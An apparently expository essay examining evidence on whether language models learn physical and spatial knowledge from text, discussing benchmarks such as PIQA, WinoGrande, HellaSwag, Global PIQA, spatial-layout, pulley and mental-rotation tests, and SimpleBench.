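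*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) proposes that a model with a real understanding of space should handle new layouts and give the same answers when the format of a layout's description changes. These tests are sensible but examine only the model's output. For physical knowledge, a closer equivalent of the Othello experiment would be to find where a language model represents that a cup in a story is on a table, change the activations to put it on the floor, and see whether a character in the model's continuation bends down to pick it up. Few researchers have tried anything like this. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), which does use probes and interventions, says that most studies of spatial reasoning in large models don't directly examine the models' internal representations.

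## What scores on physical commonsense questions show

Most of the evidence about language models' physical knowledge comes from their answers to questions. The best-known tests cover physical commonsense, which is ordinary knowledge of what objects are like and what people can do with them. Early language models did badly on these tests and later ones do well, but a high score can have several causes besides physical knowledge.

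### PIQA

Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) asked in *PIQA* whether an AI system could learn to answer physical questions without experiencing the physical world. Each item in their test, Physical Interaction: Question Answering, gives a goal and two possible solutions. One goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white using a water bottle. The right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and stop squeezing, so that suction lifts the yolk. The wrong one is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing.

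At first, Bisk and colleagues let paid writers choose any tasks and tools. The writers mostly thought of forks, knives, hammers and drills, and rarely of shower curtains or sidewalk chalk. So the team showed each writer a page from instructables.com, a site where people explain how to make things, and asked for a goal inspired by it, a solution, and a similar solution that would fail. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. Other writers checked the items, and the team dropped those on which the checkers often disagreed.

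A program then removed items whose style gave away the answer. The team trained BERT, an early Google language model, on 5,000 of the items and used it to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers. The program used simple classifiers to predict the right solution from these numbers and discarded the items that were too easy to answer this way. About 21,000 items were left.

People scored 94.9%, though this was the majority vote of annotators who had done well on a qualifying test. Random guessing would score 50%. After training on about 16,000 of the items, BERT scored 66.8%, OpenAI's original GPT 69.2%, and RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT, 77.1%. RoBERTa did little better than guessing when the solutions differed only in a word such as "before", "after", "top" or "bottom". For example, it wrongly chose the solution that removes a strawberry's stem by pushing a straw in from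 the top.

These scores look better than they are, because a model gets half of its guesses right. If a model knows the answer to a proportion k of the questions and guesses the rest from n options, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k) / n, which gives k = (ns − 1) / (n − 1)

By this formula, RoBERTa answered 54% of the questions without guessing, and people answered 90%. The formula is crude, because answers from both models and people are often partly guesses, but it makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare.

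Later models improved on PIQA without training on its questions. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022) reported that Gopher, a text-only DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scored 80.5%. By then, a system trained on six commonsense tests, including PIQA, had reached 90.1%. Li and colleagues extrapolated from smaller versions of Gopher and estimated that a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people.

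This estimate looks far too high. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 86.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. That is about two-fifths of the way from Gopher's score to people's, from a model less than a twentieth of Gopher's size. Gemma 3 also learned from images, so Gopher's lower score is better evidence of what a model can learn from text. Developers were still using PIQA well after its release; according to *Global PIQA* (2025), a multilingual successor, the technical reports on both Llama 3 and Gemma 3 include it.

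### Winograd schemas, WinoGrande and HellaSwag

An older test uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as a replacement for the Turing test. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Since changing one word reverses the answer, a fixed habit such as choosing the nearest noun gets only one of the two sentences right. The rules also excluded pairs that word associations could solve, such as one that asks whether a racecar or a school bus was going fast.

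*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly AI systems improved on the challenge, which tests whether they can work out what a pronoun refers to. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on similar pronoun problems. In November 2019, a language model scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. Davis wrote most of the schemas, but he and his colleagues now say that solving them is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding.

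WinoGrande, with about 44,000 sentences by paid writers, was meant to be harder than the original schemas. People score 94% on it. The best model in the original paper scored 79.1%, and GPT-4 later scored 87.5%. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers also reported results on it for Llama 2 and Gemma 2. WinoGrande has largely replaced the original schemas, although Kocijan and colleagues say that its items often break Levesque's rules.

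HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a short passage. In one question, a woman with a bucket is chasing a dog that doesn't want a bath, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. *HellaSwag* (2019) reports that BERT soon reached 86% on an earlier version, close to the human score of 88%. The original GPT wrote the wrong endings for the new version, and a filter selected those that fooled models but not people. People scored about 95% and the models of the time less than 50%. By 2022 the system trained on six commonsense tests had reached 93.9%. HellaSwag appears in the reports on GPT-4, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, so developers were still using it in late 2025.

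### Choosing an answer without the question

A model might pick the right answer because of how it is worded. Li and colleagues tested for this by hiding the question. They scored each answer y to a question x by the average log-probability of its tokens:

score(y | x) = (1 / |y|) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and the model's choice is the answer with the highest score. The control repeated the test without x. If the answers contain no clues to which one is correct, the model should then do no better than guessing. Chizhov and colleagues later ran a similar control on Gemma 3. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

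| | Guessing | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, with question | Gemma 3 12B, answers only | Gemma 3 12B, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 77.1 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 64.6 | 79.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 49.8 | 58.9 |

Gopher scored 30 points above guessing on PIQA, and 23 points above guessing when it wasn't shown the goal. Larger versions also did better without the goal, so part of the improvement with size came from getting better at judging the answers alone.

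Li and colleagues attribute this to surface cues and flaws in how people wrote the items, but for PIQA that is only part of the explanation. In an item about lifting an egg yolk with a bottle, anyone who understands suction can reject the wrong solution without knowing the goal, because pushing on the bottle doesn't create suction. In another item, about making an outdoor pillow, one solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the other is to do the same with a tin can. Nobody needs to know the goal to see that you can't tie a tin can. A model that answers such items without the question may be using physical knowledge, but the control can't distinguish this from picking the better-written sentence.

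Bad writing is a more likely explanation on HellaSwag, because an early language model wrote its wrong endings. Chizhov and colleagues removed the passage and found that about 68% of a range of models' choices stayed the same. Many of these unchanged choices were wrong, so memorised answers can't be the main reason. In one comparison, all ten models got the same 18% of the questions right without the passage.

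WinoGrande passes this control, since neither model beat guessing by more than a point without the start of the sentence. Gopher's 71.1% on WinoGrande is therefore better evidence of reasoning about the situation than its higher score on PIQA. But the scoring method also affects results. Gevers and colleagues measured 74% on WinoGrande for an older and smaller Gemma model, 15 points above the table's figure for Gemma 3. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt or the scoring method could shift results by up to 19 points, so small differences between published scores mean little.

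### Test questions in the training data

A high score could also result from contamination, which occurs when test items match passages in a model's training data. Developers check for this by comparing the model's scores on those items with its scores on clean ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) judged 55% of PIQA to be contaminated and estimated that this raised the scores of Llama 3 models by about 8 points. It also reported a lot of contamination and a large estimated gain for HellaSwag. It judged 6% of WinoGrande to be contaminated and estimated no gain.

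The measured amount of contamination depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Llama 2* (2023) reported that contamination seemed to have boosted HellaSwag scores, especially for the largest model. It flagged only about 8% of the items, and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found nearly the same share with a different method. Both put the largest model's advantage on the flagged items at about 7 points. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found substantial contamination from both PIQA and HellaSwag in the training data of Llama 1 and in the Pile, a widely used text collection. It also found that larger Llama models generally gained more from contamination.

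Neither kind of comparison is a proper experiment. A question about a popular household trick is more likely to match something on the web but also likely to be easier, so the estimated gain may be too large. On the other hand, searches for matching phrases miss contamination from reworded questions.

Two kinds of contamination are also different evidence about what text contains. A model that has read PIQA's answer key may have learned only which answer to choose, whereas one that read about the egg trick on a cooking website learned a physical fact from text. GPT-3 and PaLM may have learned the colours of objects in the same way, from passages that state them.

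Gopher's score of 80.5% on PIQA is less open to this objection, because its developers removed training documents that overlapped substantially with the tests. The score therefore shows that a text-only model can learn much of what PIQA tests, even if some of the score comes from cues in the wording.

As another control, Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande's sentences so that the missing word came at the end. Every model they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and from 77% to 73% on items that required physical knowledge. They also found that memorisation had a minimal effect.

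The drop is hard to interpret, though, because the scoring changed along with the sentences. On the original items, the scoring compared the probabilities of the words after the blank, while on the reworded ones it compared the probabilities of the two candidate words. Some of the new sentences may also have been awkward, since the three reviewers unanimously accepted only 85% of a sample. Even so, a model that had solved every original item by understanding the situation should have scored higher on the reworded ones.

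The original schemas had more serious problems. One common collection of training text contains 58% of them. Kocijan and colleagues also report that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more than repairing trees. In 2018, a year before models reached 90%, *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* questioned whether high scores on such tests showed common sense.

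### Faulty questions and forced choices

Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public test set, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of people. It flagged 8% of the items for having more than one correct ending and 1.1% for having the wrong ending marked as best. In 85% of the items, at least one wrong ending was absurd on its own, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats. A small Llama model scored below its average on items where the passage or the correct ending was flawed, and slightly above it where the wrong endings were flawed.

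Errors can therefore raise or lower a score. If the answer key is wrong for a proportion e of the items, a model that answers every item correctly scores 1 − e, and a higher score would suggest that a model had learned the key's mistakes. Gevers and colleagues removed 82 of WinoGrande's 1,267 validation items as unsuitable. Bisk and colleagues found that some of the PIQA answers RoBERTa was marked wrong for were in fact correct, but people needed a web search to confirm this.

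Multiple-choice tests also make the task easier by supplying the right answer. Someone in a kitchen with an egg and a water bottle has to think of using suction, while a model taking PIQA only has to judge whether suction would work better than pushing. Chizhov and colleagues tested how much models depended on this by replacing the correct answer with "none of the above". Gemma 3 chose the new option on only 8% of the PIQA questions it had previously got right, and otherwise chose a solution that wouldn't work.

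The result doesn't show that Gemma would rate the bad solutions as workable. Texts that describe a goal rarely continue with "none of the above", so a model trained to predict text may assign the phrase a low probability for that reason alone. Asking the model to judge one situation at a time avoids this problem.

### Physical knowledge in other languages

In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) asked models whether each of 356 five-sentence stories was plausible. In one story, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on, and the water gets hot. In one impossible version, the water gets cold. In another, he puts the glass in the microwave before filling it. If a model correctly rejected a story, it also had to identify the two conflicting sentences and then choose the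 physical state involved, such as temperature, from a list of 14.

Linguists translated the original Italian stories into standard Basque. A language model then adapted that version into the Western dialect, and a native speaker checked the result. The table gives the percentages for the two best models, Llama 3.1 and Latxa, which both have 70 billion parameters. Latxa is a Llama model with extra training on Basque. The last two columns cover only the impossible stories.

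| Language | Model | Judges the story correctly | Also finds the conflict | Also names the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Llama 3.1 | 87.6 | 65.3 | 36.4 |
| Italian | Latxa | 86.0 | 60.3 | 40.2 |
| Standard Basque | Llama 3.1 | 84.8 | 47.7 | 26.8 |
| Standard Basque | Latxa | 81.5 | 48.1 | 30.5 |
| Western Basque | Llama 3.1 | 74.2 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
| Western Basque | Latxa | 80.3 | 46.9 | 28.0 |

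The first column overstates the models' ability, because two-thirds of the stories are impossible and a model that rejected every story would score 67%. The models often failed to identify what was wrong with a story they had rejected. Llama 3.1 also found fewer conflicts when the problem was the order of the sentences than when one sentence was wrong (56% against 74% in Italian). A model has to track where the glass is to work out that George filled it too late, but it could detect that microwaves and cold water are an odd combination whatever the order of the sentences.

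The low scores for naming the state are weaker evidence of missing knowledge. The models were given only three worked examples, and it isn't obvious which of the 14 labels fits a glass that someone fills inside a microwave. The study includes no human scores for comparison.

Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that language models have limited physical commonsense in languages such as Basque. But the physical facts are the same in every language. If Llama 3.1 rejects a physically implausible story in Italian and accepts the same story in Western Basque, it probably has the physical knowledge but fails to understand the Basque sentences or to connect them with that knowledge. The results for Latxa, a Llama model with extra training on Basque, fit this explanation, because the training helped most in the Western dialect, where Llama had the most trouble.

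*Global PIQA* helps separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of the things its speakers talk about. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed, and native speakers checked every item. One part of the test has 100 two-option questions in each of 136 language varieties. Contributors wrote these directly in their own languages, often about local food, customs or objects. The other part has 103 four-option questions on more universal topics, translated into 131 varieties.

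The best closed models averaged over 90% on both parts. But on the translated questions, no model scored above 33% in Ekpeye or 37% in Idoma, both Nigerian languages. Guessing would give 25%. The translators also had problems, because Ekpeye has no words for the points of the compass, and a contributor reported that Urhobo has only three native colour words.

The Ekpeye result probably shows mainly that models handle Ekpeye poorly. Lingala and Plateau Malagasy are more informative because models handle both well. The best scores on the translated questions were 92% in Lingala and 95% in Plateau Malagasy. On the locally written questions, they were only 72% and 76%, even though those questions had just two options. After correcting for guessing with the formula above, the Lingala scores are about 89% on the translated questions and 44% on the local ones.

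One would expect this if models learn everyday knowledge from text and people have put little of this local knowledge online. *Global PIQA* notes that such knowledge is often common in a community but "not documented on the web". The closed models also learned from images, but these evidently didn't make up for the missing text. However, the local questions vary in difficulty between languages, and the pattern is reversed for Isoko, with scores of 60% on the translated questions and 96% on the local ones. The Lingala result therefore suggests but doesn't prove that knowledge depends on how much people have written.

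Using native speakers also didn't eliminate the wording problem. On the English questions, Chizhov and colleagues found that Gemma 3 scored 84.6% with the question and 79.7% without it. Spelling and grammar were much better than in PIQA, so some of the remaining clues may well be physical, as with the tin can.

### Two readings of a high score

Critics can accept all the scores and still argue that the scores show knowledge of sentences about objects, rather than of objects. Bisk and colleagues took a similar position before any model did well on their test. They wrote that a model might one day match people after heavy training on similar questions, but that this was "not the point", because knowledge should come from interacting with the world before anyone puts it into language.

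Defenders reply that nobody has proposed a test for any other kind of understanding. We normally accept that a person who answers such questions correctly, including new ones, understands how bottles and eggs behave. If critics mean something more, defenders ask what a system without it would get wrong.

If the critics are right that these models know only sentences, the models should have trouble when somebody rewords a question, reverses the order of events or asks what exactly is impossible about a story. The models in these studies had trouble with all three, but they still did much better than guessing on most of the tasks, and many of the models were small or several years old. The results therefore show that their knowledge was patchy, but don't show that it was only verbal. Bisk and colleagues' remark about heavy training also doesn't apply to Gopher, which never trained on PIQA.

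Sean Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, explains why no written test can fully settle whether text contains enough knowledge of the physical world. Trott had expected reasoning about rocks and vases to require physical experience, and was surprised by what text-only models could do. But researchers can question such a model only in words, and if they can write down both the questions and the right answers, a model could in principle learn those answers from text. It might even have memorised a huge table of questions and answers. Trott concludes that the limits of language as a source of knowledge are very hard to measure using only language.

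Trott still favours testing models with altered versions of a task, which can expose a shortcut, but thinks this can't remove the problem in principle. However, the argument shows only that some possible text would be enough, such as an answer key that perhaps nobody has ever written. If a model fails on questions that are easy to put into words, such as the local questions in Lingala, its failure can still be evidence that the text people actually wrote leaves something out.

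The questions a test can include also depend on its language. English speakers describe sights much more consistently than smells, but the Jahai, a group of hunter-gatherers, describe smells as consistently as sights. A test in Jahai could therefore include questions about smells that a test in English could not. A written test in any language may be unable to cover exactly how hard to squeeze PIQA's water bottle.

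## How models do on spatial and mechanical reasoning

Tests of spatial and mechanical reasoning describe a new layout or mechanism and ask about something that the description implies but doesn't state. A model might answer one of PIQA's questions about household tricks by recalling a sentence from its training text, but that text can't include a room layout that a tester has just invented. Since the question supplies the particular facts, a wrong answer usually means that the model failed to reason from them, not that its training text lacked them.

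### Finding the fridge

Suppose you are standing in the doorway of a kitchen, facing north. The fridge is 2 metres to your left, and the sink is 3 metres in front of you. You walk to the sink, turn right, walk 2 metres to the table and turn right again. Where is the fridge?

The doorway is at (0, 0), where the first number is metres east and the second is metres north. The fridge stays at (−2, 0).

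| Step | Your position | You face | The fridge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | north | 2 m left |
| Walk to the sink | (0, 3) | north | 2 m left, 3 m behind |
| Turn right | (0, 3) | east | 3 m right, 2 m behind |
| Walk to the table | (2, 3) | east | 3 m right, 4 m behind |
| Turn right | (2, 3) | south | 4 m right, 3 m ahead |

You can solve this by updating the last column after every step, but in a full kitchen that means updating every object. It's easier to keep the objects on a fixed map, update only your own position and heading, and convert to directions relative to you once at the end. From the table, the fridge is 4 metres west and 3 metres south. You are facing south, so west is on your right.

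An easy mistake is to answer "on your left", because that is the only direction the text gives for the fridge. A solver could also account for the turns but not the walking, and wrongly place the fridge directly to the right. That answer would be marked correct if the only options were left, right, ahead and behind.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in eight languages on questions about written descriptions of 100 computer-generated homes. The easiest questions asked for stated facts about single objects, and the viewpoint questions asked about directions as seen from different positions and headings. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which very probably learned from text alone, scored 89% on the easiest questions and 26% on the viewpoint questions. The viewpoint score combines 10% when the model had to answer directly and 43% when it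 was told to think step by step. The step-by-step instruction didn't help every model, and it lowered a small Qwen model's viewpoint score by 16 points.

On viewpoint questions, GPT-4o scored 77% when it only had to check a rotation, but 2% when it had to produce the result itself. Replacing the English prose with structured text left GPT-4o's viewpoint score almost unchanged (34% against 32%) and DeepSeek's slightly lower, so difficulty with the prose doesn't explain the low scores.

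Pan and colleagues also tested people, with at least three native speakers of each language answering without taking notes. The participants scored about 41% on questions about how a scene changes after a series of events, and 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues conclude that people and models share a bottleneck in holding a layout in working memory when it is described in text.

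People skipped some of the viewpoint questions, and skipped questions counted as wrong, so the human result is less striking than it sounds. Anyone with a pencil could solve the kitchen problem above. The pilot mainly shows that such questions are very hard to solve mentally, which is roughly what a model must do when it answers directly. Pan and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length. They predict that letting models write notes would raise the average viewpoint score from about 14% to between 35% and 50%, and DeepSeek's 43% in English is already in that range.

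### The same tasks in text and in images

If models fail at layouts because they have only read about space, showing them a picture of the layout should help. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) lets us compare the two by presenting most of its 15 tasks both as pictures and as text, with grids of characters replacing the pictures. For example, a model moves through a building by reading a series of small character maps, each centred on its current position, and then has to give the direction from one landmark to another.

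The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that also learned from images. Guessing would score 25%.

| Task | People, text | Claude, text | People, images | Claude, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sequence of taps on blocks | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 56.5 |
| Add two grids of dots by a rule | 98 | 91.5 | 98 | 48.0 |
| Judge a direction from another object's position | 75 | 50.0 | 80 | 21.8 |
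| Point to a landmark after a walk | 66.7 | 29.2 | 82.9 | 32.5 |
| Recognise a rotated shape | 90 | 37.5 | 78.5 | 29.9 |

Claude did better with text than with images on four of the five tasks, and by a wide margin on three. The rotation task isn't a fair comparison because the text version used two-dimensional shapes and the image version used three-dimensional ones. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues say the two versions match closely for the tasks involving taps, dots and a change of perspective. On those tasks, Claude seems to have had more trouble reading the pictures than reasoning about the layout.

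On the landmark task, by contrast, Claude scored close to chance in both forms. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also checked that models could read the inputs and answer non-spatial questions about them, so the format probably wasn't the cause. Claude had learned from pictures and was given a map, but it still couldn't identify a landmark's direction, so the failure is hard to attribute to the limits of text.

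Mistral 123B, a language model without vision, scored 88.5% on the tap task and 92.5% on the dot task, but 44.8% on perspective. Training on text was evidently enough for tracking positions on a grid, but much less so for imagining the view from somewhere else. Another task shows a partly filled container and asks where the water will be when the container is tilted. It had no text version because the team found no natural way to represent it in characters.

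Ramakrishnan and colleagues answered the question in their title with "Not yet." That was a verdict on the models of October 2024.

### Pulleys described in code

A mechanism adds another difficulty, because the solver has to work out what the parts do to one another as well as where they are. In a pulley system, the mechanical advantage is the factor by which the system reduces the force needed to lift a load. Without friction or stretching, the work done on the rope equals the work done on the load:

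F × d(rope) = W × d(load), so MA = W / F = d(rope) / d(load)

Here F is the pull on the rope, W is the weight of the load and each d is the distance moved. If the load hangs from a pulley with rope running up on both sides, each side carries half the weight. The mechanical advantage is 2, and the person pulls two metres of rope to raise the load by one metre. Ceiling pulleys that only redirect the rope don't change the advantage, so a system with four pulleys can still have an advantage of 2.

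Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave models pulley systems written as drawing code, which lists the coordinates of every rope, pulley and weight. They ran three studies between February 2024 and May 2025 and included no human scores.

In the first study, models had to estimate the mechanical advantage of a pulley system, which was always a whole number from 1 to 5. The best of the four models, GPT-4o, was right 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimates tended to rise with the true value, but mostly because they rose with the number of pulleys. The models' estimates didn't depend on the height of the ceiling or the thickness of the rope, which are irrelevant to mechanical advantage.

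In the second study, each question showed a working pulley system and a jumble of the same parts, and the models had to pick the one with the greater mechanical advantage. They averaged 80.7% correct, and Claude 3 Opus reached 92%. Their explanations were often wrong even when the answer was right. GPT-4's explanation for choosing one working system was that it had more pulleys, although both drawings had three.

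In the third study, the useless system was neatly connected, but pulling the rope put no force on the load. Accuracy fell to 50.8%, which is no better than guessing. When Robertson and Wolff swapped the left and right drawings, a model that did well on a pair in one order was no more likely to do well on it in the other.

In a jumbled system, the ropes don't meet the pulleys, and a model can notice this without understanding pulleys. To reject the neatly connected system, it has to follow the rope from the hand to the load and check what each section pulls on. Physics textbooks explain how pulleys work, so the models probably didn't fail because of missing text. They seem to have relied on partial rules, much like the networks that learned taxi routes without a consistent map. Robertson and Wolff tested only GPT-4, two of its variants and Claude 3 Opus, none of which had been trained to reason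 at length.

### A rotated D and a J

That training matters a great deal on a test from psychology. One item asks people to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom centre. The solver has to remember that the D's straight edge was on the left and its curve on the right. After the turn, the curve is on top and the straight edge underneath. The J hangs from the middle of that edge with its hook at the bottom, forming an umbrella.

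Psychologists have generally thought that people can do this only by forming a mental picture. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 100 people and a range of models 60 such items, 48 of them new, presented entirely in words. People averaged 2.85 out of 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3.35, and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, averaged 3.65.

GPT-5's score rose as it reasoned more before answering, from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 2.53, 2.97 and, at the highest setting, 3.35. OpenAI's o3 did worse with pictures: its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when it generated an image at each step. The 1–4% of people who report having no mental images may be a human parallel. They do almost as well as everyone else on imagery tasks, and many say they use verbal strategies, though people's accounts of how they solve problems aren't very reliable.

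GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also learned from images, so their scores don't isolate what a model can learn from text. All the text-only models in the study were open, and no open model matched people. Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored lowest, at 1.58. But its counterpart with vision scored only 1.99, and the difference was not statistically significant, so a lack of images doesn't explain much of the gap between Qwen 3 and GPT-5.

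*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) argues that mental rotation is especially hard to put into words because it is a continuous process. People take longer to compare two shapes the further they have to turn one of them. They may well be turning the shape continuously in their minds, but a machine doesn't need to pass through the intermediate angles. A quarter turn to the left moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x), a rule found in many textbooks. A model can rotate a shape without anything like a picture by writing down a few key points and applying the rule to each.

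Few models seem to reason reliably about space. *Spatial-IQ* (July 2026) reported scores on a 90-degree mental rotation task that ranged from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude. The correlation between how well a model rotated a scene and how well it counted the objects in it was only about 0.15, so success at one spatial task is weak evidence of success at another.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a set of 213 plainly worded multiple-choice questions that people without special training usually find easy. It covers space and time, social situations and trick wording. A question in this style might list the numbers of ice cubes someone drops into a hot frying pan over several minutes and ask how many are still whole at the end. The arithmetic is irrelevant because the ice will have melted.

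Each SimpleBench question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The human average is 83.7%, according to the test's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*.

| Model | Score | When |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 2024 |
| o1-preview | 41.7% | 2024 |
| GPT-5 | 56.7% | 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | late 2025 |
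| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | September 2026 |

The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from an older copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard. The June score comes from Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter, and the September scores come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). GPT-4o scored barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing. Models reached the human average about two years later, so the title of the test's own page is out of date.

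Fable 5.1's lead over the human average is too small to show that the best models are now better than people at these questions. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, and with only 225 answers, chance could easily move it by five points in either direction, which is more than the lead. The test also mixes spatial questions with social ones and wording traps, so the total score doesn't measure how well a model reasons about layouts. Still, these are the everyday questions that were supposed to expose a system that had only read about the world, and the leading models' scores can no longer be distinguished from people's.

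### Why research physics may be easier than a kitchen

Models have done even better on physics that very few people can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in October 2026, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists checked and found errors in their own solutions.

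One of the problems is to find the spacing of the first disturbances that form just above a flat plate when a fluid flows over it. The solver has to set up a three-dimensional region, solve the equations of fluid flow numerically, extract the velocities at the right height and measure the spacing. Astra solved this problem. The only one it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

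The models also did well without web access, and Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. On ordinary university problems, *Physics* (2025) lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 90.4% overall and 89.2% on classical mechanics.

One model could calculate the flow over a plate while another lost track of a fridge, partly because the tests were different. Chandra and colleagues let the models write and run programs, while Pan and colleagues' models had to work in words alone. The kitchen problem takes a few lines of code, so a current model with a code tool would probably solve it easily. The models also differed, since GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than any model in the pulley or kitchen studies.

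But a deeper reason may be what people write down. A physicist can't assume that readers already know the result, so a paper defines its symbols, states its assumptions and shows at least the main steps. This is close to the opposite of reporting bias, which keeps sentences like "she was now facing south, so the fridge was on her right" out of novels. Textbooks explain the geometry, but presumably few texts apply it step by step to a kitchen. A model that learned to reason from text would therefore have had much more practice with derivations than with keeping track of directions in a room.

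On this account, text contains the knowledge but few demonstrations of using it, and training could make up for that. Problems about layouts are easy to generate and check, so they suit reinforcement learning. Developers may have cared more about other subjects. SimpleBench suggests that GPT-4o did so badly because OpenAI had optimised it for mathematics and coding.

In formal physics, as with the altered riddles, the known version of a problem sometimes interfered with the new one. One problem changed the number of dimensions in a published calculation from five to four, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both still used the published five-dimensional formulas. Opus took its starting data from a related paper, although the question gave different data. Chandra and colleagues' problems mostly extend existing results by known methods, so they show that models can carry out physics calculations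 but don't show whether models can decide which calculations are worth doing.

### Whether the failures are fundamental

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026) surveys research on what models get wrong. It calls a failure "fundamental" if it is usually intrinsic to the architecture of language models and shows up across many tasks. Examples include limited working memory and trouble inferring a rule from a few cases. The causes it reports include the next-token objective, attention that spreads too thinly over complicated input, and the lack of physical experience in systems that "learn passively from text alone".

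The example about inferring rules is out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's full design, so the architecture may have changed too, but nothing suggests that it is no longer a language model.

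Song and colleagues could reply that the weakness remains and that long reasoning compensates for it. The imagery results partly support this, since GPT-5 did much worse than people when it reasoned very little. But people also need pencil and paper for long division, and we don't conclude from this that they can't do arithmetic.

The explanation that models lack physical experience is harder to test. Images alone clearly don't fix the problem, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse with pictures than with text. Acting in a real kitchen might, but a simulated one with checkable answers might work as well. The low rotation scores from July 2026 are more likely to reflect a lasting weakness than anything in the older studies, though they predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Robertson and Wolff's third pulley test would be worth repeating on those two models, with and without letting them reason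 before answering, because a model can't pass it by counting pulleys.

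## How later models did on the examples critics chose

Critics of language models often pick a question that anyone can answer, show that a model gets it wrong, and conclude that the model lacks a more general ability. Other people then try the question on newer models, which usually do better. Both sides choose which questions and answers to publish, so the reruns need as much scrutiny as the original failures.

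### LeCun's table

In January 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that no text explains why an object moves when someone pushes the table it is on. The explanation is friction. If the table accelerates at a rate a, an object of mass m needs a force of ma to keep up. Friction can supply at most μmg, where μ is the coefficient of static friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The mass cancels, so the object rides along as long as

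a ≤ μg

If μ is 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared. A table accelerating from rest at that rate would reach 1 metre per second in about a quarter of a second, after moving about 13 centimetres. People usually push furniture more gently, so LeCun's answer is right for an ordinary push.

Above the limit, the object slips but friction still drags it forward. If the coefficient of sliding friction is 0.3 and somebody jerks the table forward at 8 metres per second squared, then after a fifth of a second the table has moved 16 centimetres and the object only 6. A tall object may fall over before it slips. A uniform block tips when the acceleration exceeds g times its width divided by its height. A block 7 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres tall therefore tips at about 2.3 metres per second squared.

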